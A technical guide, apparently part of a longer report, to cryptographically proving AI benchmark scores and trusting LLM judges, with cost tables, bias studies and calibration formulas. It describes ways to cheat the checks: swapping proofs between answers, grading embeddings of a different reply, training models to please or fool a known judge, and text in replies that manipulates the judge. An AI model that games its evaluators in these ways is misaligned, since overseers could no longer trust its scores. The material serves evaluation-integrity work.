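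The verifier still needs b(4) = 14 in step 4 and must know that it comes from the committed weights. VRMaaS commits to the weights as polynomials, using a method called KZG. If b(4) is 14, then b(k) − 14 is divisible by k − 4. Here b(k) − 14 is 3k − 12, and dividing it by k − 4 gives exactly 3. With a false value of 15, the division would leave a remainder. To open the commitment at a point, as this step is called, the prover commits to the quotient, and the verifier tests the division using only the commitments. VRMaaS also checks that the opened value is the one used in the matrix product. Otherwise a prover could prove the computation with one set of weights and open a commitment to another.

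### What VRMaaS costs

Liao and colleagues tested Skywork reward models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on texts of 128 to 1,024 tokens, using one A100 GPU. They package each score with its proof, the openings, and identifiers for the request and the software, and call this package an artifact.

| Model and text length | Sumcheck and lookup proofs | Weight openings | Whole artifact |
|---|---|---|---|
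| 1B, 256 tokens | 6.7 s | 37.9 s | 49.8 s |
| 1B, 1,024 tokens | 28.2 s | 55.4 s | 94.3 s |
| 3B, 512 tokens | 14.2 s | 94.3 s | 122.9 s |
| 8B, 512 tokens | 20.7 s | 154.6 s | 206.1 s |

An auditor can verify an artifact in 1.94 to 5.11 seconds. The times for the whole artifact are averages of one to five runs. There is no whole-artifact time for the 8B model on 1,024 tokens with the current software, but the openings alone took 198.3 seconds.

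If the auditor chose the 8B reward model for the example test, and each question and answer fit into 512 tokens, producing the 100 artifacts would take 100 × 206.1 = 20,610 seconds, or about 5.7 hours, on one A100. Checking them would take seven to nine minutes. The developer would also have to prove that its own model wrote the answers.

The weight openings take three-quarters of the time in the 8B case, and the prover must make new ones for every artifact because the random points depend on the request. In a test, unlike in an online service, all 100 answers exist before the proving starts, so a prover could fix all the computations first and then open the weights at shared random points. VRMaaS doesn't do this across requests, but Solberg's results suggest that sharing work helps. Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove one sequence of 4,096 tokens and 253 seconds to prove four together, while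 four separate proofs would take 370.

### Tie the proof to the right request

A correct proof can still be attached to the wrong answer. Liao and colleagues tested this with a generic inference proof, using two very small models. The generic proof protected the output and its own bytes, but it remained valid after they substituted any of the following:

- the identifier of the request
- the commitment to the model
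- the numerical configuration
- the identifier of the verifier software
- the order of the proof's steps
- an old result in place of the new one

In a graded test, a developer could use the last kind of substitution to submit the proof of one passing answer for all 100 items. VRMaaS's verifier checks these fields, and a reduced version of the system rejected all six substitutions. The full system rejected 13 kinds of tampering at each of three model sizes and accepted the unaltered artifacts. A generic proof system could do the same if its statement included these fields. The statement for the 500-item test includes them through its commitments to the items, the grader and each reply.

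VRMaaS would be unsuitable for this test as it stands because it does not prove that the embeddings came from the reply being graded. Its proof starts from the embeddings, so it does not cover tokenization, the conversion of tokens into embeddings, or the choice of the last token. The artifact includes a hash of the reply, but a developer could hash the model's poor explanation, give the reward model the embeddings of an excellent one, and obtain a valid artifact with a high score.

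Proving the embeddings would close most of the gap. The embeddings are stored in a table with one row per token, so the circuit can look them up. Sable's proof already includes this step. The circuit would then open C_Y, the commitment to the reply, and check that the judge's input contains the same text. Sable doesn't prove tokenization either, so the rules for the tokenizer still apply.

VRMaaS can also produce a 164-byte proof for a blockchain. That proof covers only some of the checks, so anyone verifying a grade needs the full artifact.

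### How rounding changes verdicts

The proof applies to an integer version of the judge, whose verdicts can differ from the original's. For each setting, Liao and colleagues took 200 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair rated better by the benchmark, and counted how often the two versions of the reward model disagreed on which answer should score higher.

| Reward model | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
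|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 2% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 6.5% |
| 3B | 1% | 2% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 8B | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4% | 6% |

The versions agreed on 93.5% to 99% of pairs. Disagreement grew with the length of the text, and the largest model was no more stable than the others. The 6% comes from only 200 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3.5% to 10%.

Suppose that 6% of the verdicts in the example test flip. The original judge passed 61 of the 100 answers, so six flips could produce any even change from −6 to +6, and a score from 55 to 67. The total for the whole test would then be between 63.8% and 66.2%, instead of 65.0%. If every verdict has the same 6% chance of flipping, the expected score is

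61 × 0.94 + 39 × 0.06 = 59.7,

with a standard deviation of about 2.4. The expected score falls because there are more passes to lose than fails to gain. For a model that passed only 20 answers, it would rise to 23.6. Random flips therefore make good and bad models look more alike. (The 6% comes from comparisons between two answers, so the rate for pass marks could be different.)

Solberg's measurements on school mathematics show the same pattern in text that a model writes step by step. The integer and original versions of Qwen3-32B differed by only 1.7 points on GSM8K, but the original alone solved 54 problems and the integer version alone solved 31. This means 6.4% of the marks changed, and most of the changes cancelled out. An auditor should count changed verdicts separately, because comparing total scores would miss most of them.

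Flips are most likely when the judge's top two answers have similar logits. Solberg measured this gap on multiple-choice questions. The median was 8.3 for Qwen2.5-32B and 5.6 for Qwen3-32B, and the integer version changed the gap by about 2 for both models. The same rounding error therefore flips more of Qwen3's answers. For a one-token judge, the auditor can measure the logit gap between PASS and FAIL on spare items and estimate how many verdicts could flip.

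A written assessment has more chances to drift, because one changed token can alter everything after it. The integer version of Qwen3-32B began 527 of its 1,319 GSM8K answers in a conversational, step-by-step style, compared with 92 for the original. A similar change in a judge could prevent the verdict rule from finding PASS or FAIL.

The simplest remedy is to make the integer version the official judge from the start. The auditor develops the rubric with it, compares its verdicts with human marks and commits to it. The proof then covers the judge that the auditor tested, so any difference from the original no longer affects the score's validity. This seems practical because Solberg's software runs the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B at 27.5 tokens per second for a single request, slightly faster than a common 8-bit version on the same GPU.

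If the auditor has tested only the original judge, the statement should rest on a drift limit that the auditor set beforehand. Liao and colleagues suggest accepting a configuration without a warning if, among other conditions, the two versions agree on at least 97% of pairs and their scores differ by no more than 0.5 on average. The 8B model on 512 tokens fails both tests, with 96% agreement and an average difference of 0.94. On 1,024 tokens the average difference is 2.3, and it needs a finer configuration under their rules.

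More precise arithmetic reduces the drift but takes longer to prove. In Sable, storing two of the attention inputs in 12 bits instead of 8 would remove 37% of the integer version's extra prediction error on Qwen2.5-32B. Solberg estimates that this would increase proving time by 30% for 4,096 tokens and 68% for 16,384.

Song's system needs no integer version, so it avoids the drift, but its random samples could easily miss a single small change that turns a narrow fail into a pass.

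An integer judge can also fail to produce a result if an internal number goes out of range. Solberg found no such case in 3.45 million tokens of ordinary text or in 160 sequences designed to cause problems. But someone who knows the judge's weights could search for a reply that triggers one, so the statement's fallback for missing proofs must also cover the judge.

### Choose between an open and a secret judge

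Anyone can recompute the commitment to an open judge. In Sable, the verifier downloads the published weights, runs the public program that converts them to integers, and compares the resulting hash with the one in the statement. A second hash covers everything outside the weights, such as rounding constants and lookup tables. Solberg warns that the verifier must never take either hash from the prover. Anyone can also try an open judge on their own examples, including the developer, who could train a model to get favorable verdicts from it.

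Of these systems, Sable suits a large open judge best if the verifier may read the replies, because one proof covers the whole assessment. Generating one hundred proofs of up to 4,096 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one RTX PRO 6000 GPU. The proofs would total about 13 GB, and a verifier with one processor core and no GPU could check them in about half an hour.

However, Sable's proof is not zero-knowledge. Leaking an open judge's weights doesn't matter, but the judge's prompt contains the developer's reply and the auditor's rubric, which are both private in the example test. Replacing the tokens in Sable's public statement with commitments would not be enough to hide them, because the proof also reveals intermediate values that depend on the text. Solberg plans to wrap the proof in zero-knowledge layers but has built only the first components.

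If the developer isn't allowed to see the judge's weights, the judge's owner has to prove the verdicts, because the prover needs the weights. The owner then has to receive the developer's replies. A published commitment shows that the same secret judge marked every answer, but nobody else can check what kind of model it is. Gong and colleagues demonstrate that a valid commitment does not show that secret weights form a real model of the declared size.

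VRMaaS keeps most information about the weights private, but its auditors see the opened values. In the toy example, the auditor learns from the value 14 that −3w₁ + 4w₂ = 14. If a later request opened the weights at k = 6, the auditor would also learn that −5w₁ + 6w₂ = 20, and could solve the two equations for the weights, 2 and 5. A real weight matrix has millions of unknowns, so recovering them all would take far more requests. Liao and colleagues say that hiding the values would need a different kind of opening.

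Anthropic's FlashProve fully hides the weights. By default it proves a single next token, which suits a one-token verdict. According to Solberg, this proof handles texts of up to 1,024 tokens, enough for the example's 800-token prompt. A batch of 24 such proofs takes 223 seconds on an H100 GPU, so 100 verdicts would take five batches, or about 19 minutes. Committing to the model takes another 39 minutes, but only once. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts the overhead at 70 to 95 times. A written assessment would need either a proof for each token or FlashProve's optional check of the whole reply, which applies a looser test than greedy choice.

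*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) describes a system that can hide the input as well as the weights. It proves each layer separately and links the proofs with hashes, and the auditor sees only a commitment to the embedded text. Its lookup tables have 65,536 entries each and caused almost no loss of accuracy. But the largest complete transformer layer that Wang proved had a width of 128, compared with 5,120 in Qwen2.5-32B, and models that small are far too weak to judge free text. Proving that layer took 94 seconds on a CPU.

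| System | Hides the judge's weights? | What the proof covers | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRMaaS | Mostly | One score, starting from the embeddings | 8 billion parameters |
| Sable | No | A whole reply, starting from the tokens | About 32 billion parameters |
| FlashProve | Yes | Normally one token after up to 1,024 others | 400.7 billion parameters |
| NanoZK | Yes | The layers of one pass, with the input optionally hidden | One layer of width 128 |

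For the example test, an open judge with a one-token verdict is probably the best choice. The developer can run it without sharing the replies, anyone can recompute its commitment, and the circuit needs no rule for finding the verdict. The developer would still need a proof system that handles a large judge and keeps the prompt secret, and neither VRMaaS nor Sable currently does both. Until one does, the developer can show the 100 replies to the auditor in confidence. The auditor already has the rubric and can check Sable proofs or run the integer judge again. Everyone else has to trust the auditor for those 100 marks, but anyone can still check proofs of the other 400.

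## Decide how far the judge's verdicts can be trusted

Suppose the developer has proved that the committed judge passed 61 of the 100 free-text answers. The proof shows that this judge, using this rubric, gave these verdicts. It is no evidence of how many answers are good, which is what most readers want to know. A judge that passed every answer longer than three paragraphs would yield equally valid proofs. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* draws the same distinction for secure hardware, which can show that an approved model processed an unaltered proposal but not that the model assessed it well.

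To find out whether the verdicts are right, someone has to compare them with the verdicts of people who know the subject.

### Agreement with experts

Mathematical proofs written in ordinary language are a good test of a judge, because experts mostly agree on whether a proof is correct. Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, recruited 13 people who had reached at least the final selection stage for the International Mathematical Olympiad. In four weeks they marked 5,062 model-written proofs as correct or incorrect. About a tenth of the proofs had two markers, who agreed 90.4% of the time, which implies each person was wrong about 5% of the time. Language models then judged 292 of the proofs.

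| Judge | Accuracy, one verdict | Accuracy, majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 89.3% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.4% | 88.1% |
| 8-billion-parameter model trained on the corpus | 83.8% | 88.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.8% | 84.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 70.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.4% | 60.8% |

The best judge was about as accurate as the people. But only 36% of the 292 proofs were correct, so a judge that rejected everything would have scored 64%, more than GPT-4.1. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of good answers in the test. The small trained model is the most interesting judge for a proved evaluation because a smaller judge takes less work to prove, though it was less accurate on problems unlike those in its training data.

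People agree less about everyday questions. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, asked three researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers, then excluded one under quality criteria set in advance. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs. A panel of older open-weight judges matched their verdict on 57.1% of the pairs where they agreed, compared with 42.1% for always giving the most common verdict.

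If a question has a reference answer, a model trained only to compare answers can do better than a larger general model. Liu and colleagues trained such a checker, CompassVerifier, in three sizes. On VerifierBench, their collection of hard-to-grade replies, the 3-billion-parameter version was right 85.0% of the time, the 32-billion-parameter version 90.8%, and GPT-4.1 81.1%. The largest version reached 95.1% on knowledge questions but only 84.1% on mathematics. In these tests, CompassVerifier gave its verdict without a written assessment, which keeps the proof short.

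In the 500-item test, CompassVerifier could replace the number rule for the 200 short answers. It doesn't suit the 100 explanations, because it needs a reference answer to compare against, and the VerifierBench test set leaves out proofs and open-ended questions. The auditor should also commit to the prompt the checker was designed for. On the hard part of another benchmark, switching from that prompt to the benchmark's own lowered the largest CompassVerifier model's accuracy from 89.7% to 86.8%, and two other checkers stopped following the instructions altogether.

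### Biases towards family, length and position

A judge tends to favour its own answers and those of related models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without seeing which model wrote them. To separate bias from quality, the researchers compared the rank a judge gave its own answer with the average rank from the other seven judges. On average, judges ranked their own answers 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

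Hiding the authors' names therefore does little to reduce the bias. When Ansari and colleagues revealed the names, the bias fell by about 8%. Removing the rubric also made little difference. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so these results show that judges disagree systematically but not which of them is right.

Self-preference bias persists even when the criteria are precise yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked judges whether programs passed particular unit tests, which the researchers could check by running the tests. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when a program had failed a test, GPT-5 marked it as passed about 20 times as often for its own programs as for those of unrelated models. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted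 scores by up to 10 points.

Judges also favor answers from other models in their own family. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, no judge saw its own answers, but judges from each of the four model families gave answers from their own family between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points more support than judges from the other families did. Familiar wording may be part of the reason. Text from the same family was about twice as predictable per token to the judges, and controlling for this reduced the estimated family effect by 61%. If the developer of the tested model also developed the judge, or trained the model on the judge's output, the auditor should pick another judge.

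Answer length matters too. In the ranking by Ansari and colleagues, doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with an improvement of 1.31 places. Longer answers may be more complete, but the same researchers cite an experiment in which some judges gave long answers high scores even when the answers belonged to different questions.

When a judge compares two answers, their order affects its verdict. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, 55.4% of verdicts switched to the other answer, and 78.8% did for the Gemma judge. Random guessing would reverse about half, so these judges were choosing by position. A judge that marks one reply against a rubric avoids this problem. If the template asks whether the reply is better than a reference answer, the prover has to run the judge in both orders and prove both runs.

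### Repeated runs and different judges

Hosted judges can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature zero, the setting that always selects the most likely token. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the run unchanged. The outcome (win, loss or tie) differed on 21.2% of the prompts, but the total score moved by only about one point because the changes nearly cancelled out. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured rates of changed verdicts from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The likely cause is floating-point rounding in the serving system.

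A proved integer judge doesn't vary in this way, because the same input always gives the same verdict, but it is no more likely to be right about close cases. In Yorke's repeated runs, 43.4% of the prompts that had been ties changed their outcome, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner.

Yorke's results also suggest that one-token verdicts are more repeatable than written assessments. Judges that returned only a label changed 2.0% to 7.0% of their outcomes on a second run, while judges that reasoned first changed 17.7% to 21.2%. But with the standard criteria, the label-only judge scored the tested model 4.09 points lower than the reasoning judge did and declared ties on 43.5% of prompts instead of 18.5%. Its instructions also omitted some checks for errors, so the missing reasoning may not explain the whole difference. An auditor who wants a one-token verdict should compare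 the verdicts of that exact version of the judge with those of experts.

Switching to a different judge usually changes the verdicts more than rerunning the same one. Ayyagari listed 15 pairs of models in which one was expected to beat the other. With the main judge, 12 of these expectations held in all ten runs, but only 8 held with every judge that evaluated them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), runs of the same judge agreed 86% of the time, even when the judge sampled its words at random, while different judges agreed 76% of the time.

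### Training a model to please a known judge

Committing to the judge stops anyone from replacing it after seeing the results. But a developer who knows the judge before committing the weights can have the model write thousands of practice answers, run the judge on them, and train the model to write answers like those that pass. The later proofs would still be valid, since the committed model did write the evaluation answers and the committed judge did pass them.

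Such training isn't always harmful. Models that Liu and colleagues trained with rewards from CompassVerifier did better on three mathematics tests than models trained with rewards from the rule-based program Math-Verify. Dekoninck and colleagues had o4-mini choose the best of eight proofs it had written for each problem. With ordinary selection methods, the share that people judged correct rose from 26% to 36%, though the gains stopped after about five candidates. Answers that a good judge scores higher are better up to a point, after which the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, such as scoring long answers or familiar phrasing too highly.

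The model's reply can also contain text meant to influence the judge directly. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 studies and describes attacks that manipulate a judge through the material it assesses. The system in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* looks for hidden characters and text that reads like an instruction to the assessor, and includes everything it finds in a report for the auditor.

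The committed grader for the 500-item test should include a similar filter and a rule for handling flagged replies. If the score will be advertised, the rule can count those replies as failures. That rule would not work for a dangerous-capability test, because a developer who wants a low score could train the model to trigger the filter in its most dangerous answers. People should read the flagged replies instead.

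### Hide the judge, or use several

The auditor can commit to the judge and reveal it only after the developer has committed the weights, as with the test items. Without the random value in the commitment, the developer could identify the judge by checking each of the few dozen plausible open ones.

Hiding the judge in this way adds almost no computation, but it works only once for each judge, and the developer cannot point out faults in the judge beforehand. The developer could also train the model to score well with all the popular open judges at once. A practical compromise is to publish a list of, say, five judges that experts have already checked, and use the random seed to pick one after the weights are fixed. The developer can examine all five, but would have to train the model to score well with every one of them to be sure of a benefit.

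A third party can hold a secret judge and use it for longer. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* recommends secrecy because applicants who knew the model and rubric could write for the model instead of improving their research. But in a model evaluation, the third party sees the developer's replies, and outsiders cannot check the judge for biases. Each score also reveals something about the judge, so the third party has to limit how many models a developer can submit.

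Using several judges makes the verdict depend less on the faults of any one. Pombal and colleagues combined five judges from different families by majority vote. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and favoured their answers less than they did individually, but some bias remained. Including accurate judges helped more than including judges from different families.

If three judges each made mistakes on 10% of answers and their mistakes were unrelated, a majority would be wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three prefer long answers, they will often be wrong together. The prover also has to prove three verdicts for every answer. The auditor must fix the panel's members and voting rule in advance, because the choice of members can decide the result. In the experiment by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a balanced panel.

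### Measure the judge's errors and correct the score

A pass-or-fail judge's sensitivity is the share of good answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad answers it fails. If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80 grades 100 answers, 40 of them good, it passes 38 of the good answers and 12 of the 60 bad ones. The measured pass rate is then 50%, ten percentage points above the true rate of 40%.

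To work back from the measured rate to the true rate θ, start from

measured rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

and solve for θ:

θ = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that gives (0.50 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.75 = 40%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who devised it for medical screening tests. If the judge in the 500-item test had the same error rates, its 61 passes would correspond to about 55 good answers, and the total score would fall from 65.0% to 63.7%.

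The two error rates come from a calibration set, a collection of answers that experts have already marked. If the set is public and the judge is open, anyone can run the judge on it and count the errors. If the set has to stay secret, the auditor can prove the counts. The auditor commits to the answers and to the experts' labels zⱼ, where 1 means good and 0 means bad, before running the judge. The proof then establishes that the committed judge gives these answers verdicts vⱼ such that:

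- every label zⱼ is 0 or 1
- the labels include m₁ ones and m₀ zeros
- Σ zⱼ · vⱼ = a, the number of good answers that the judge passed
- Σ (1 − zⱼ) · (1 − vⱼ) = b, the number of bad answers that it failed

The four counts are public. With m₁ = m₀ = 100, a = 95 and b = 80, the verifier calculates 95/100 and 80/100 and applies the formula outside the proof. The proof must use the same judge commitment, prompt template and verdict rule as the test. Otherwise someone could calibrate a careful judge and grade with a lenient one. The proof doesn't show that the experts' labels are right. If the experts are wrong 5% of the time, even a perfect judge will seem to make mistakes.

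The corrected score also needs a margin of error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula that combines the uncertainty from the test and the calibration set. For 100 test answers and the 200 calibration answers above, the 95% interval around the corrected 40% runs from about 25% to 54%.

An auditor who can pay experts to mark 200 calibration answers could have them mark all 100 test answers instead, and would not need the judge. Calibration makes more sense when the judge must mark thousands of answers or when the experts are not allowed to see the developer's replies. Even with an unlimited number of test answers, though, the judge in the example gives an interval only about 8% narrower than the experts would get by spending the same effort on marking test answers directly.

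Lee and colleagues show that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 85% on both to improve on human marking alone. None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier task for judges.

### When the correction fails

The correction still works if the share of good answers differs between the calibration set and the test, but the judge must make errors at the same rates on both. Its error rates may differ if the tested model's bad answers are more convincing than those in the calibration set. Throughout the table, the true rate is 40%, and the correction assumes the calibrated sensitivity of 0.95 and specificity of 0.80.

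| Actual specificity on the tested model's answers | Measured rate | "Corrected" rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50% | 40% |
| 0.60 | 62% | 56% |
| 0.40 | 74% | 72% |
| 0 | 98% | 104% |

Training a model to score well with the judge has this effect, because it produces bad answers that the judge passes. An impossible result such as 104% would raise suspicion, but 72% would not. The opposite error matters for a dangerous capability. If a developer trained the model to write dangerous answers that the judge doesn't recognise, and the judge's sensitivity fell to 0.50, the measured rate would be 32% and the corrected rate only 16%.

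Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a serious failure that occurred without any deliberate tuning. On the biology questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Gemma 3 12B was truly 4.8 points better than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points worse. Correcting both models' scores with one shared calibration set made the error larger, putting Gemma 33.0 points behind (95% interval 19.4 to 49.3).

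The cause was the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, which measures how well a judge separates good answers from bad. It was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 for Gemma's, where the judge did little better than chance. A small denominator magnifies every error. Fiedler recommends calculating it separately for each model and making a weaker claim if it is low or differs between them. The correction can still mislead when the models pass this check. In mathematics, the difference between their denominators could have been due to chance, but the shared correction still turned a near tie into a clear defeat for Gemma.

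### Have people review a random sample

The best protection against both problems is to calibrate the judge on the tested model's own answers. After the weights are fixed, the auditor draws a random sample of the graded replies and has experts mark them without seeing the judge's verdicts. The auditor can derive the sample from Hash(a‖C_W‖"review"), which uses the same two values as the model's random seed, so neither party can control the selection. The commitment to each reply shows that the experts and the judge read the same text.

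The correction is simple:

estimate = judge's rate on all answers + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passed 61 of the 100 answers. In a sample of 25, it passed 15 and the experts passed 12, so its pass rate was 12 points too high. Subtracting 12 points from 61% gives a corrected estimate of 49% for all 100 answers. This correction works even if the developer tuned the model to the judge, because the experts grade the tuned answers. If the experts and the judge disagree on five of the 25, the margin of error is about 15 points. Reviewing 50 answers with the same rate of disagreement reduces it to about 9 points, and reviewing all 100 removes it.

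Fiedler tested PPI++, a refined version of this method that adjusts the weight given to the judge. In the biology comparison it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8. Expert marking also takes time (four weeks for the proof corpus), and the reviewers have to see some of the developer's private replies. Readers then have to trust the reviewers' marks, because no proof covers them.

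### Who should choose the judge

For an advertised capability, the organisation that runs the benchmark should choose one open judge for all developers, so that their scores are comparable and customers can try the judge on examples from their own work. But every developer can prepare for a public judge, and the organisation may unknowingly pick one that favours a particular family of models. Drawing the judge from a published list after developers have fixed their models' weights reduces their ability to prepare for it. Excluding judges related to the tested models reduces the risk of favouritism.

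The developer has some claim to choose the judge, because it pays for the proofs, knows what the product is for, and can select a judge that its proof system supports. But it could also try several judges and commit to the one that gives the highest scores. On MultiChallenge, replacing the judge raised GPT-4.1's score by almost eight points. A developer that chooses its own judge should therefore publish an expert review of a random sample. Preferably, it should also publish the replies so that customers can apply a different judge.

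For a safety claim, a regulator or independent evaluator should choose the judge and keep it secret until the model's weights are fixed. A developer can benefit from a judge that overlooks dangerous answers, and readers would find this flaw hard to notice. The developer knows the model's behaviour best and can keep hazardous material in-house. These are good reasons to ask its advice on the rubric, but they don't justify giving it control of the judge.

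An independent evaluator can also choose a bad judge. An overly strict judge could delay a safe model, and the developer cannot object to a judge it hasn't seen. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that judges disagree more on some safety criteria than on others. The evaluator should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity for each criterion and each language in the test, and publish the counts with the result. The developer should be able to appeal to human reviewers, but appeals alone would correct only the errors that hurt the developer.

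A corrected average is not enough if even a few dangerous replies matter. Suppose 10 of 1,000 replies are dangerous and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80. It will flag nine or ten of the dangerous replies along with about 198 harmless ones. People have to read all the flagged replies to find the dangerous ones, and a random sample of the rest to estimate how many the judge missed.

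## Add up the cost and choose what to prove

Proving every mark in the 500-item test would take a few hours on one GPU if the replies are short, and more than two days if they are long. It takes less computation to prove only a random sample, run the grader in secure hardware, or show the replies to an auditor who marks them again. But these methods require readers to trust something besides cryptography, or to accept that a few false marks may go undetected.

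### A cost model

The computing time for a fully proved test is

total = S + N × (I + L + G) + A

N is the number of items. For each item, I is the time to prove the tested model's inference, L is the time to link that proof to the grader, and G is the time to prove the grade. S is the time for one-off work, mainly committing to the weights. A is the time to add up the marks and combine the proofs.

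For a large model with secret weights, the best measured figures are for Anthropic's FlashProve. Solberg reports a speed of about 111 tokens per second on one H100 GPU. A batch of 24 texts takes 223 seconds, so the 21 batches needed for 500 items take 78 minutes. The table combines this with the earlier estimates for a zkVM and a one-token judge.

| Part of the test | Proving inference | Linking | Proving grades |
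|---|---|---|---|
| 200 short answers | 31 min | Under 1 s | Under 1 s |
| 200 coding tasks | 31 min | Part of the grading | 26–58 min |
| 100 free-text answers | 16 min | Under 1 s | 19 min |
| Total | 78 min | Under 1 s | 45–77 min |

These figures rest on three assumptions: each question and reply fit into 1,024 tokens, FlashProve's optional check of a whole reply takes no longer than its default check of one token, and hiding the text as well as the weights would not slow FlashProve down. Nobody has yet linked these systems in practice.

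Committing to the tested model adds 39 minutes, and a judge of the same size would need another 39. The total is then between 3.4 and 3.9 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is $10 to $12, far less than the salaries of the people who write and review the grading program.

Proving the grading of the short answers takes almost no time if the grader shares a proof with the model. Sable processes about 1.8 billion lookups per second, so the 4,000 lookups for a regular expression take about two microseconds. A separate proof for each answer would add a fixed overhead of perhaps half a second, which is still small.

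For interpreted code, grading can take as long as inference or longer. The 26 minutes in the table apply if every solution finishes quickly, and the 58 minutes apply if 20 of them reach the step limit.

A judge adds a second round of inference. In the example, this round takes even longer than the first because the last of the judge's five batches is mostly empty. With Sable, a written assessment from a 32-billion-parameter judge would take about 2.6 hours instead of 19 minutes.

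Grading takes up a smaller share of the total if the tested model reasons at length before answering. FlashProve's measured limit is 1,024 tokens, so the estimate has to use Sable, which handles smaller models and isn't zero-knowledge. At 398 seconds each, 500 sequences of 16,384 tokens would take 55 hours and cost about $140 at the GPU price Solberg uses. If the grader reads only the final answer, grading still takes about 45 minutes, just over 1% of the total time.

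The last term, A, is small if the developer publishes the proofs as a bundle, because the only extra proof is the one that adds up the 500 marks. But a FlashProve proof is about 18.8 MB, so 500 take up 9.4 GB. To compress them into one short proof, the developer has to prove that the verifier would accept each of them. Solberg's verifier computes 4.2 million hash steps per proof. At 2.8 microseconds per step, proving these would take about 12 seconds per proof, or 98 minutes for all 500, not counting the time for commitments.

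### What it costs to prove the tested model

Proving time has fallen quickly. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on checking inference, cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters. FlashProve averages 9 milliseconds per token for a model 57 times as large, though it processes whole batches on different hardware.

The table lists costs measured on complete models. It leaves out projections and sums of separately timed operations, such as those of Liang and colleagues.

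| System | Model | Measured proving time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashProve | 400.7 billion parameters | 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 | One H100 GPU |
| Sable | About 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | One RTX PRO 6000 GPU |
| zkLLM | 7 billion | 33.6 s for 1,024 tokens | One A100 GPU |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 s for 153 samples from one response | One GPU |
| DeepProve | 270 million | 86 tokens per minute | CPU server |
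| zkAgent | GPT-2 (124 million) | 0.3 s per generated token | CPU server |

The figures for zkLLM, DeepProve and zkAgent come from Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, who timed zkLLM themselves and took the other two figures from the developers' papers. They also list the company Attestable, which claims 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, as of 12 August 2026 Attestable had not published enough for an outsider to repeat the measurement or said which proof system it uses.

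A single published time can be misleading, even for one system. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports 388.3 seconds for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model, almost 12 times the result in the table. The tests may have differed in hardware, text length or the steps timed. A developer should therefore time a few real items before committing to a budget.

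Song gives FlashProve's overhead as 71 to 93 times, relative to the time an ordinary server takes to read the same text. Generating a reply takes longer per token than reading it, so the proof would multiply the compute time of an evaluation run by a smaller factor.

Short items take more proving time per token than long ones. When Xia and colleagues doubled the text from 1,024 to 2,048 tokens, zkLLM's proving time rose by only 42%, because part of the work depends on the weights rather than the text. In another system that proves fine-tuning steps, opening the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model took about 11.5 seconds whether the text had 64 tokens or 2,048. Proving many test items together spreads this fixed work over all of them.

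Memory is often a tighter limit than time. Xia and colleagues found that a fine-tuning proof for a 13-billion-parameter model needed 45 GB of GPU memory, too much for a 40 GB card. In their tests, DeepProve failed on a 7-billion-parameter model in every configuration. FlashProve needs about 260 GB of RAM in addition to a GPU.

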